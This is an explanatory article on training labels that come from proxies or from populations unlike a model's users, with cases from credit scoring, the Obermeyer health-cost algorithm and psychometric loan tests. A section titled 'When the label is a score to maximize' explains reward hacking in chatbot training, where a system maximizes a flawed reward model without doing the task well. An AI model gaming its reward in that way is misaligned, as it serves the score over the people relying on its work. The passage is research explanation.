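# When training labels come from people unlike a model's users: cases from credit, health, hiring and language models

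## What it means for a training label to be wrong for a model's users

Much of the software that scores loan applicants, patients and job candidates is built with supervised learning. A program takes a large file of past cases, each with a recorded answer, and fits a rule that reproduces those answers from the other facts in the file. The recorded answer, called the label, might be whether a borrower missed a payment, how much a patient's care cost the following year, or how a supervisor rated a new hire. Chatbots learn partly this way too, from records of which of two replies a person preferred.

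Labels can mislead in two ways. They can record something other than what the decision needs, as when a hospital wants to know who is ill but its records show whose care was expensive. They can also come from people unlike those the model will serve, as when a bank trains on salaried clients in the capital and then lends to market traders. The hospital needs a different label, while the bank may need only the same label from traders.

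### Targets, proxies and populations

The target is the quantity a decision should depend on, and the proxy label is the recorded quantity that developers use instead. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives typical pairs: models predict the cost of care in place of medical need, loan default in place of creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews in place of job performance. The paper writes the target as Y∗ and the proxy as Y. The target depends on the decision. A lender that cares only about its losses can take default itself as the target, and the proxy is then a missed first payment, which the lender learns about within weeks.

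The training population is the people whose cases supplied the labels, and the deployment population is the people the finished model scores or serves. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a cough classifier trained on recordings from hospitals and then used by members of the public, who cough into a phone app.

Populations can differ in their mix of people. This is covariate shift, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels for each input alone. A lender that begins advertising to students has a covariate shift if students repay as students always did. Under conditional shift, the outcome itself changes for people who look the same to the model: after a factory closes, applicants with the same age, income and payment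 history as last year's default more often. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) calls such changes prevalent in tabular data, the rows and columns that banks and hospitals keep, because important variables are missing from the table. (Usage is not settled. *TAFFY* (2026) gives the name "conditional shift" to the reverse case, in which the features change within each outcome class.)

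Selective labels exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that a lender observes repayment only on loans it made, and that an employer observes performance only among people it hired. A credit model's training population therefore usually lacks the applicants the lender turned away.

Developers usually check a model with a held-out test, in which they set aside some of the data before fitting and later compare the model's predictions with the labels in that part. A bank might fit on four fifths of its old loans and test on the rest. A common summary is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Credit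 analysts often prefer the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an outside check on 38,455 hospitalizations then found that the tool had an AUC of 0.63, or a Gini of 0.26, and missed two thirds of sepsis episodes.

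Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so neither would change if every predicted risk were ten points too high.

### Splitting the error in two

Write P for the training population, Q for the deployment population and x for the features the model sees. E_P[Y|x] is the average label among training cases with features x, and a flexible model with plenty of data will predict roughly that number. The decision needs E_Q[Y∗|x], the average of the target among the people with those features whom the model will actually score. The gap between the two is the label specification error. Adding and subtracting E_Q[Y|x] splits it:

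E_P[Y|x] − E_Q[Y∗|x] = (E_P[Y|x] − E_Q[Y|x]) + (E_Q[Y|x] − E_Q[Y∗|x])

The first bracket, the population term, compares the same label across different people. The second, the proxy term, compares different quantities for the same people.

Suppose 10% of a lender's past self-employed borrowers under 30 missed their first payment. Among new applicants of the same type, 14% would miss it, and 20% would eventually default. The model predicts 10%, but the true default rate is 20%, so the error is −10 percentage points. The population term is 10 − 14 = −4 points, and the proxy term is 14 − 20 = −6 points.

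A held-out test on the old data shows none of this. Among the self-employed under 30 in the test set, about 10% missed their first payment and the model predicted 10%, so the measured error is zero. A larger test set would only make that zero more precise. To measure the −4, the lender has to collect first-payment records from the new applicants, and for the −6 it has to wait until their loans have ended.

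The two terms can also cancel. If 6% of the new applicants would miss the first payment and 10% would eventually default, the population term is +4, the proxy term is −4, and the model's 10% is right by accident. If the lender then retrains the model on first-payment labels from the new applicants, the model will predict 6%, which is 4 points too low. The paper *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that Meta uses to vet proxy measurements, makes much the same division. It names measurement error and distribution shift as the sources of bias, and warns that checks on a labelled sample can look adequate even when the sample is unrepresentative.

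The formula applies at one value of x at a time, so covariate shift alone leaves the population term at zero. It can still change the average error across applicants. If the proxy term is −6 points for the self-employed and zero for everyone else, a rise in the self-employed share from 10% to 50% of applicants changes the average error from −0.6 to −3 points. In practice, a model trained on few self-employed borrowers will also predict badly for them, and the formula leaves out this error.

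Selective labels affect the population term in a way that depends on what the earlier decision-maker knew. If loan officers approved people on x alone, approved and rejected applicants with the same x do not differ on average, and the term is zero wherever there are labels. If the officers never approved anyone with a given x, E_P[Y|x] is undefined there, and reweighting the approved borrowers cannot supply it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail for selective labels even when the decision-maker had no private information. Private information makes the problem harder. If an officer met the applicants and lent only to those with a convincing business, the approved borrowers are unusually good risks at every x. *Identification and Inference for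 Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this complication for cases such as judges' decisions.

The split measures the proxy term in the deployment population, which is an arbitrary choice. A proxy may track its target well in the training population and badly elsewhere. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) uses separate error terms for how good the proxy is before any shift and how much a shift degrades it. The two-term version combines both in the proxy term. That suits a developer who wants to know whether a label will work for the people now being scored, but it can make a label look inherently bad when it was good before the shift.

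### Health cost in place of health need

Two cases from American medicine each come close to showing one term alone. The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, shows population error. It is designed to estimate the right quantity, but it performed poorly in Black patients, probably because its developers had calibrated its algorithm mainly on White patients, according to Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. They also report that a wrong target was far more common in their work with hospitals, insurers and regulators, though they were already known for finding one.

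Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that US health systems used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. They obtained the scores that one widely used product had given to primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims and medical records. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The software used a year of claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

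The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute the lower spending to barriers to care and to the way the health system deals with Black patients.

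This is why a high overall correlation between cost and need gave so little protection. If the gap between label and target were unrelated to patients' characteristics, it would mostly add noise. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves for linear regression that when the gap correlates with people's characteristics, the prediction errors also correlate with them.

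To measure the harm, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is an ideal, because the simulation used data on chronic conditions that no model would have had in advance. In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted three new models in the same way on a random two thirds of the patients, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third.

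| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that group | Share of active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Because the split was random, training and test patients came from the same hospital and the same years. The population term is therefore zero by construction, yet the share of Black patients still nearly doubled when the label changed, which makes this a clean example of proxy error. The group that the third model selected accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending and more of its illness. Doctors' judgment had not closed the gap, since 19.2% of the patients who actually enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulated random draw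 from the same score bands.

Obermeyer and colleagues concede that cost was partly a legitimate thing to predict, since the programmes existed partly to save money and the whole industry used cost as its measure. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. The playbook notes that patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the count probably understates illness among people with poor access to care. If so, the 26.7% is too low.

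The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the data, inputs and fitting procedure the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In an October 2019 letter, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its product Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do." The reply was accurate, but predicting cost well does not show that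 a model predicts patients' health needs well.

The case has since become a standard one in research on medical data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses it to test a method for choosing among candidate labels from a small sample, here 1,024 patients. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), covered health care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule would cover the care-management software because its inputs included age and sex, even though the software's fault was in its label. The provision was still in the code in February 2026. In June the health department announced that it would not enforce parts of the wider rule that a court had struck down, but those parts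 concern the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge's *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination* (2026).

### When the label is a score to maximize

The care-management software only predicted a faulty label; its training did not reward it for finding patients whose costs misrepresented their health. A reward, by contrast, is a score that training pushes a system to raise, and for chatbots it often comes from a second model fitted to human preferences. Suppose this second model rates 1,000 possible replies to a question, gets 999 right and gives the top score to one worthless reply. Its average error is tiny, and it would pass a held-out test, but a chatbot whose training fully maximizes the score will give the worthless reply every time. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated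 Proxies* (2026) links it to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. The underlying fault, a label specification error in the score itself, is called reward misspecification. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from earlier work, under which a proxy reward that correlates with the true one is hackable if maximizing it leaves the system with less true reward than its starting behaviour earned. Where an error occurs therefore matters more than the average size of the errors. In the analysis of *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad output that scores above the truly best one can lead to hacking, while a bad output with a middling score may only slow training down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesizes that the problem grows with a model's ability, because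 a more capable system finds more ways to score well without doing the task well.

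## Credit models trained only on approved borrowers

A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them, so it trains its next credit-scoring model, usually called a scorecard, only on approved borrowers. It then uses the scorecard to judge everyone who applies.

This harms both training and testing. The training data contains few or no examples of the people the lender usually refuses, so the scorecard's predictions for them are extrapolated from people who look different. The held-out loans used for testing have the same gap, so the results measure how well the new scorecard ranks people whom an older scorecard has already passed. That can be a poor guide to how well it will rank future applicants.

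The damage is worse if the lender refused people for reasons not recorded in the scorecard's data. Let x be an applicant's recorded features, and let a = 1 if the lender approved the applicant and so observed the outcome y. Labels are "missing at random" if P(a | x, y) = P(a | x), meaning that among applicants with the same x, those who would default were as likely to be refused as those who would repay. This holds if the lender computes a score from x and always follows it. Labels are "missing not at random" if refusal also depended on something that predicts default and is absent from x. For example, a loan officer might have overruled a good score after learning of a court judgment for debt, or an old scorecard might have used a feature that privacy rules now forbid. Either would make the new scorecard too optimistic about refused applicants. A lender cannot tell from its own files whether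 labels are missing at random, because it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused.

### Random approvals at a lender in Spain

The direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random and see whether they repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a lender that did this. The lender was Monedo, a German online company formerly called Kreditech, which had employed several of the researchers. The loans were microloans to customers in Spain, which is not an emerging market, but the scorecard had 2,409 features for each application, making it more like those of phone-app lenders than a traditional bank's. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row.

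| Group | Applications | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after scoring | 39,579 | 39% |
| Rejected after scoring | 18,047 | unknown |
| Granted at random, without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |
| Total | 59,593 | |

The bad rate in the random sample was 1.7 times the 39% rate among accepted loans. Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the applicants in the sample whom it would normally have accepted went bad at that same 39% rate, those it would have refused went bad at a rate between 73% and 84%. The sample was also expensive because it contained about 1,300 bad loans, some 530 more than the same number of ordinary approvals would have produced. That expense explains why so few lenders have such a sample.

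Much of the 27-point gap between 39% and 66% must come from the mix, since the scorecard was meant to refuse people whose features looked risky. The population term is different because it compares people with the same features. Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that the labels were closer to missing at random, because Monedo's approval process was fully automated. But a scorecard can still go wrong when labels are missing at random. In their simulation, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on one feature, the range where applicants were most common. A model has to extrapolate across a range with no labels, whatever the reason they are missing.

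They first measured how much testing only on accepted borrowers distorts estimates of a scorecard's performance. They trained scorecards on part of the accepted loans, estimated each one's performance in several ways, and compared the estimates with its actual performance on the random sample. AUC estimates from held-out accepted loans had a root-mean-square error of 0.123. Reweighting, which gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the wider pool, did no better, with an error of 0.128. Bayesian evaluation, the method they propose, had an error of 0.011.

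Bayesian evaluation includes rejected applicants in the test set by giving them provisional labels. The lender combines accepted loans, whose outcomes it knows, with rejected applications from the same period, keeping the two groups in their original proportions. It then labels each rejected applicant at random, using the probability of default from its old scorecard. An applicant scored at 70% is labeled a defaulter in about seven draws out of ten. The lender computes the AUC, or any other measure, on the combined set, then redraws the random labels and repeats the calculation until the average result settles.

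Bayesian evaluation helps, even though its probabilities come from a scorecard with the bias at issue, because it restores the mix of applicants. It adds no new facts about repayment, but a rough estimate of how risky the missing applicants were turned out to be much better than leaving them out. In the simulation, a test on accepted loans predicted that 1.4% of the applicants a scorecard approved would default, when the true figure was about 21%. Bayesian evaluation roughly halved the error, to about nine points. It became less accurate as the simulated lender overruled its scorecard more often for reasons not recorded in the data.

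Testing models only on accepted loans can mislead a lender even when it only wants to choose between them. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), who worked at or with Kreditech, trained scorecards with different settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted loans and once on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so choosing the scorecard that performed best on accepted loans was about as useful as choosing one at random.

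The second half of the 2024 study concerns training. Reject inference is the practice of guessing labels for rejected applicants and adding them to the training data. The crudest version labels them all as defaulters. The version that Kozodoi and colleagues developed, bias-aware self-learning, guesses only where a guess is fairly safe:

1. A program called an isolation forest measures how much each rejected applicant resembles the accepted ones. The lender drops those who resemble them least, because any guess about them would be unreliable, and those who resemble them most, because they would add little.
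2. The lender fits a simple logistic regression to the accepted loans and scores a random batch of the remaining rejects. It labels the lowest-risk scores good and the highest-risk scores bad, leaves the middle alone, and takes more bad cases than good ones, since rejected applicants default more often.
3. It adds these cases to the accepted loans and trains the real scorecard, a more powerful model built from many decision trees, on the enlarged file.
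4. It checks the new scorecard with Bayesian evaluation and returns to step 2 for another batch, stopping when the performance no longer improves.

Step 2 deliberately uses a weaker model because its probabilities were better calibrated and it can extend a trend beyond the range of the accepted borrowers, which decision trees cannot do. Most of the benefit came from the filtering in step 1.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC on the random sample | Bad loans among those approved |
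|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last column averages over approval rates from 20% to 40%. The Heckman model estimates approval and default together, which allows for unrecorded factors that affect both. It is the classic tool for labels missing not at random, and in the simulation it outperformed self-learning once the lender overruled more than a fifth of its scores. On the real data, the best method raised the AUC by a modest 0.018, about a seventh of the error that a lender makes when it tests on accepted loans. A lender without a random sample could therefore easily adopt the wrong method without noticing.

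Kozodoi and colleagues reach a similar view by estimating profits. On a $375 loan, where the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, they estimate that self-learning adds $2.97 in profit and better evaluation, which helps the lender choose how many people to approve, adds $29.27. They based the loan size and interest rate on American consumer-loan statistics, though they also describe the $375 average and the 50% loss as reflecting Monedo's business history. The $29.27 figure also looks too high, because elsewhere in the paper the gain is at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on such a loan. Even at $21, better evaluation would add more profit than self-learning. Both methods require the lender to keep records on people it refused, which is itself a privacy problem.

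### Phone records and a telecom that approved nearly everyone

*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2018) studies a telecom that was moving subscribers from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which are a form of credit. The firm applied only minimal fraud checks because it wanted to learn about the risks. It operated in a South American country with a GDP of about $6,000 per person, where 34% of adults had a bank account and 89% of households had a mobile phone. The data, obtained through the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, a company that sells credit scores, cover practically everyone who took the offer, 7,068 people in all. Of these, 11% were at least 15 days late with a payment.

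For each subscriber, they had a record of calls and text messages before the switch, typically covering 16 weeks, with times, durations and cell towers but no content. They used these records to compute about 5,500 indicators, such as how regular someone's usage was from week to week, whether it was rising, and how many places the person called from. No single indicator had a correlation with repayment above 0.16. Combining the indicators predicted repayment better than any one alone, and much better than models fitted to the same people's credit-bureau files.

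| Data and model | AUC, same period | AUC, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau, random forest | 0.516 | 0.507 |
| Credit bureau, logistic regression | 0.565 | 0.550 |
| Phone, random forest | 0.710 | 0.631 |
| Phone, logistic regression | 0.760 | 0.595 |
| Phone, within-week random forest | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| Phone, within-week linear regression | 0.633 | 0.593 |

The two standard phone models scored 0.719 and 0.766 for the 1,025 people with no bureau file, so the method worked as well for people a bureau cannot score. Even with the most conservative phone model, the fifth of subscribers ranked riskiest defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth ranked safest.

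The right-hand column is closer to what a lender would get. Björkegren and Grissen trained on people who had switched before the median date and tested on those who switched after it, and the best model's score fell from 0.760 to 0.595. Part of the fall comes from using only half of each person's phone history in this test, but some of it probably reflects a shift over time. If subscribers who joined in a certain week were unusually bad payers, and phone use also happened to look different that week, a standard model would use that coincidence to predict repayment in other weeks. The within-week models compare people only with others who joined the same week, which makes them less accurate in the first test but steadier in the second. All the phone models still beat the bureau models on later customers.

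The bureau benchmark was weak because only 31% of the people in the sample had two or more institutions currently reporting on them, and the researchers fitted their own models to bureau files instead of using a bureau's commercial score. The credit was also unusual because customers who did not pay lost phone service until they settled the bill. A cash loan from an app carries no such penalty, so people may treat it differently.

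### When people change their behaviour to suit the score

The telecom's subscribers did not know anyone would score their calls. People who want a loan have a reason to find out, and they can easily change how they use their phones. Once they do, the same phone record no longer indicates the same kind of person. The scorecard itself causes this conditional shift, and a lender could face it even after training on every applicant.

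*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) develops a scoring rule that accounts for people gaming it. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and a person's natural level is x. The paper assumes that each further change in behaviour costs more than the last (a quadratic cost with parameter c), so the person moves to x + β/c. An ordinary regression picks the β that best predicts the outcome y from x. The robust version picks the β that best predicts y from x + β/c. It therefore accounts for the distortion its own weights will cause, and tends to rely less on behaviours that are easy to fake. With many behaviours, c becomes a matrix C, because an incentive to change one behaviour can also change another.

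To measure how hard each behaviour is to change, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) ran an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics. Financial regulations kept them from making real loans, so their app imitated a lending app and paid cash. In some weeks it offered a participant money for a single behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. They estimated the cost parameter, c, from the size of the response. The online appendix to their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gives c as 0.035 for sending texts and 0.480 for making calls, so the same payment per action would produce about 14 times as many extra texts as extra calls. Incoming calls were even harder to change.

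In other weeks the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them, from their phone use, as high earners or as intelligent. Some participants got only that message, while others also saw the formula, with sliders to try out different amounts of calling and texting. In the 2020 version of the study, revealing the formula reduced accuracy by 23% on average for the standard rules and by about 8% for the robust rules.

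The 2026 appendix gives more detailed results, based on predictions from the fitted model of behaviour. For income, when people don't know the formula, the typical error is $3.57 with the standard rule and $3.58 with the robust rule. Disclosing the formula raises these errors to $3.88 and $3.59. For intelligence, disclosure hardly matters with either rule.

Even before anyone had a reason to cheat, these rules predicted little, because phone behaviour explained only about 2% of the variation in income or intelligence-test scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to incentives than about how well lenders would do. Participants also didn't have to repay the money they earned, whereas someone who games a credit score ends up with a debt. There are signs that borrowers do it anyway. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which raising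 one's loan limit was among the top five reasons for saving in a digital account.

Lenders commonly respond by keeping the formula secret and retraining as behaviour changes. In one of the researchers' simulations, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 with honest data and 3,961 once people gamed it. One round of retraining reduced the error to 626 and a second to 8.4. After a thousand rounds it was 1.96, still slightly above the robust rule's 1.94. If nobody had gamed the robust rule, however, its error would have been 9.2, far worse than the standard rule's 0.27.

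### Current practice, and what is known about women borrowers

Scores of this kind are now widespread. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, mapped 448 firms that score credit with non-traditional data and drew on interviews with more than 30 experts. The most common input is now transaction data from mobile money, digital wallets, shop payment terminals and bank statements. Call records are one source among many. Fully automated scoring is rare. Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, approves very small loans automatically when a score based on mobile-money data exceeds 0.9, but many other firms use fixed rules or combine a model with manual adjustments.

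That matters because a fixed cutoff on a recorded score leaves labels missing at random, while manual adjustments may not. Another risk is that a score trained on one lender's approved clients may be used on another's applicants, since about 60% of the mapped firms supply scoring and lending software to other institutions. The IFC report does not evaluate any model's performance. It cites the published version of Björkegren and Grissen's study of phone bills for the claim that machine learning beats traditional scores for people with thin credit files.

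It reports that women at Eshandi get slightly higher scores than men and are more likely to receive repeat loans. Yellow Factoring in Cameroon says women repay more reliably, and at Vexi, a Mexican card company, women's credit limits rise above men's over time. Singhal and ElShazly take these results as evidence that women are good borrowers whom lenders overlook.

They may well be right, but these results cover only approved borrowers. According to the same report, women are less likely to apply for credit and more likely to be refused when they do. If lenders hold women to a higher standard, the women they approve will repay better than the men, even if female and male applicants are equally good risks overall. Repeat loans and credit limits are even weaker evidence, because the lender decides both. Loans granted at random, as at Monedo, would answer the question.

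The IFC found that most current scorecards leave gender out. If women do repay better than men with the same records, these models treat women unfairly. Such a model predicts the average default rate of everyone in its training data with a given record, which is close to the men's rate where most past borrowers were men. For women the population term would then be positive, and the model would overstate their risk. Björkegren and Grissen point out a further problem, which is that a shared phone gets a single score. That score remains a fair prediction for the owner only if people share phones in the same way in the training data and in use.

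The IFC report recommends that lenders publish applications, approvals, loan sizes and repayments by sex. These figures would reveal a gap in approvals, but not how the refused women would have repaid.

### Repayment and the borrower's benefit

So far the target has been repayment, which suits a lender that cares about its losses. A government or development bank that supports digital lending usually wants borrowers to be better off. Repayment is only a proxy for that, because people can repay a loan that did them no good or default on one that got them through an emergency.

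This proxy is harder to replace than the hospital's cost label was. The benefit of a loan is the difference between how a person fares with it and how they would have fared without it. Only one of those outcomes can be observed for each person, so records of past loans cannot contain the right label. A randomized trial can, however, estimate the average benefit for a group.

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports such a trial, run with an app-based lender in Nigeria. The lender's loans typically lasted 28 days, at 15% to 22% interest a month. Between August 2019 and February 2020, 46,937 new applicants entered the experiment. The lender approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its normal score cutoff to the other half. It also randomly varied the size of the first loan, from about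 $3 to $36. About three months later, the researchers interviewed 1,618 of the applicants by phone.

Among people the cutoff would have excluded, automatic approval raised borrowing from the lender by about $30 and improved an index of subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations. Most of the improvement came from fewer symptoms of depression. Automatic approval had no significant effect on income, spending, the ability to cope with shocks, or women's economic empowerment, and larger loans did not detectably change well-being. The journal version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reports the same pattern.

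An effect of 0.281 is surprisingly large. The researchers compare it with an average of 0.105 for cash transfers worth about eleven times as much as the extra borrowing. They suggest that a small sum helps people more when they need it than a larger sum that arrives on someone else's schedule. But the effect may also look large because the survey came too early, when borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received. The people interviewed were volunteers who made up 3.4% of everyone in the trial, and 76% of them were men.

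The gain in well-being appeared to be larger for applicants with low credit scores and for the unemployed, though the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. If the differences are real, they matter for the choice of label, because repayment is then a systematically biased proxy for benefit. A lender that ranks applicants by expected repayment would put those who would benefit most near the bottom. The lender could not reverse the ranking, because it would lose money and close, but with a subsidy or a small loss allowance it could set the cutoff lower than repayment alone would justify.

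Evidence from other countries gives no strong reason to expect large benefits or harms on average. Blumenstock, Park and Robinson review the welfare studies and find little sign of consistent gains. One evaluation found improved resilience and another found improved well-being, while no study found a statistically significant negative effect. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* also reports that the average customer has not gained economically. It cites descriptive studies, which cannot establish cause, that record growing problems with debt stress, hidden prices, overcharging and abusive debt collection. When a borrower pays a hidden fee in full and on time, the training data still label the loan a success.

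## Personality tests for small-business loans

A lender that has no credit file or phone records showing what an applicant has done can ask the applicant to take a test. Bailey Klinger and Asim Khwaja of the Harvard Kennedy School founded the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab (EFL) in 2010 to sell such tests, according to Pacific Standard's *Can a Test Tell If You're a Good Entrepreneur?* They had many potential customers, since private credit bureaus covered just 7% of Africans and 13% of South Asians, as The Economist's *Tests of character* (2016) reports.

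The idea came from hiring, where employers have long used tests of intelligence, conscientiousness and integrity to predict how well people will do a job. EFL reasoned that personality and intelligence would help predict whether a business would earn enough to repay a loan, and that integrity would help predict whether its owner would be willing to repay. According to *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Screening and Access to Credit* (Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi, 2015), the original components were a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include conscientiousness and extraversion; a memory test that asks people to repeat strings of digits; a set of visual puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices; and a questionnaire on honesty.

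To turn test answers into a credit score, EFL needed answers from people whose repayment history it knew. It tested people who already had loans, because testing new applicants would have meant waiting for their loans to run. *Enterprising Psychometrics and Poverty Reduction* (Klinger, 2013) describes a sample of 1,580 small-business owners at six lenders in Peru, Kenya, Colombia and South Africa. All had held their loans for at least six months. Borrowers were classed as "bad" if they had fallen at least 30 days behind at some point in the past six months. Loan officers had separate targets for recruiting late payers, who made up 29.7% of the sample.

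The researchers told participants that their answers would not affect their dealings with the lender. Psychologists call this a low-stakes setting, unlike a real loan application, which is high-stakes. Klinger cites older research in which people rarely distorted their answers to such tests, even with something to gain, but he also worries that his borrowers may have distorted theirs less than real applicants, who would try to look good. To raise the stakes a little, the researchers held a prize draw for a netbook computer and gave participants an extra entry for each correct answer. But only the memory and puzzle questions had correct answers, so the draw gave participants no reason to exaggerate their honesty.

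### The same questions with a loan at stake

Some banks later made the test compulsory for loan applicants, which allowed a direct comparison. The fullest account is Dlugosch's doctoral thesis, *A Human Resources Approach to Entrepreneurship* (2016). Dlugosch, Klinger and the psychologists Michael Frese and Ute-Christine Klehe published a version as *Personality-based selection of entrepreneurial borrowers to reduce credit risk* (2018).

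Researchers compared 421 existing bank clients in Kenya, who took a personality test for research, with 7,607 Kenyan applicants, who knew the bank would use their score to approve or reject them. Both groups answered the same 86 yes-or-no personality questions and 78 questions about theft and dishonesty.

| Scale | Mean, existing clients | Mean, applicants | Gap, in standard deviations of existing clients |
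|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 45.1 | 83.5 | 1.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 19.5 | 24.6 | 1.4 |
| Extraversion | 21.9 | 26.0 | 1.0 |
| Emotional stability | 3.9 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| Openness to experience | 6.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The gaps are widest on integrity and conscientiousness, where people can easily guess which answers a bank would prefer. The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for gender, line of business and revenue.

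The researchers then tested whether a model built in one setting would work in the other. They took 342 people from each group, 167 of whom had defaulted. For each group, they fitted a logistic regression to a random 80% of the people. They tested both models on the remaining 20% of each group.

| Model built on | Gini on existing clients | Gini on applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing clients | 35.0% | 1.8% |
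| Applicants | 5.9% | 20.9% |

A Gini of 1.8% is equivalent to an AUC of 0.509, barely better than chance. A lender that built its model on existing clients and tested it on a held-out sample of them would have seen the 35.0% and had no reason to suspect a problem.

This is a conditional shift, and the incentive to look good would be enough to cause it. An integrity score of 70 is about one standard deviation above average among existing clients, so a model trained on them would treat someone with that score as unusually honest. Among applicants, the same score is about three quarters of a standard deviation below average. People need some knowledge of the formula to game a score based on phone use, but they can more or less tell from the questions which answers will score well on an honesty questionnaire.

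### Why the order of applicants can change

If every applicant added 38 points to their integrity score, the lender's problem would be easy to solve, because the model would underestimate everyone's risk but rank people as before. The Gini falls only if some people gain more than others. Suppose a reliable trader scores 60 in a research survey and an unreliable one scores 40. If the reliable trader adds 10 points when applying for a loan and the unreliable one adds 45, the unreliable trader ranks higher.

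Dlugosch's second study looked for signs of such uneven changes in a larger sample from 16 developing countries, which included the Kenyans. The sample had 35,774 applicants and 1,715 existing borrowers. (The thesis's abstract gives the total, 37,489, as the number of applicants.) The researchers compared the skewness of the score distributions. Skewness is zero for a symmetrical distribution and negative when scores bunch near the top with a tail of low ones. For integrity, it was 0.02 among existing borrowers and −0.57 among applicants. The corresponding figures were −0.02 and −0.65 for conscientiousness, and 0.13 and −1.36 for extraversion.

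They also report that applicants' scores fit a lopsided curve called a mirrored Gumbel distribution better than the usual bell curve. The improvement was slight. For integrity scores, the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve was 0.10 with the Gumbel and 0.11 with the bell curve.

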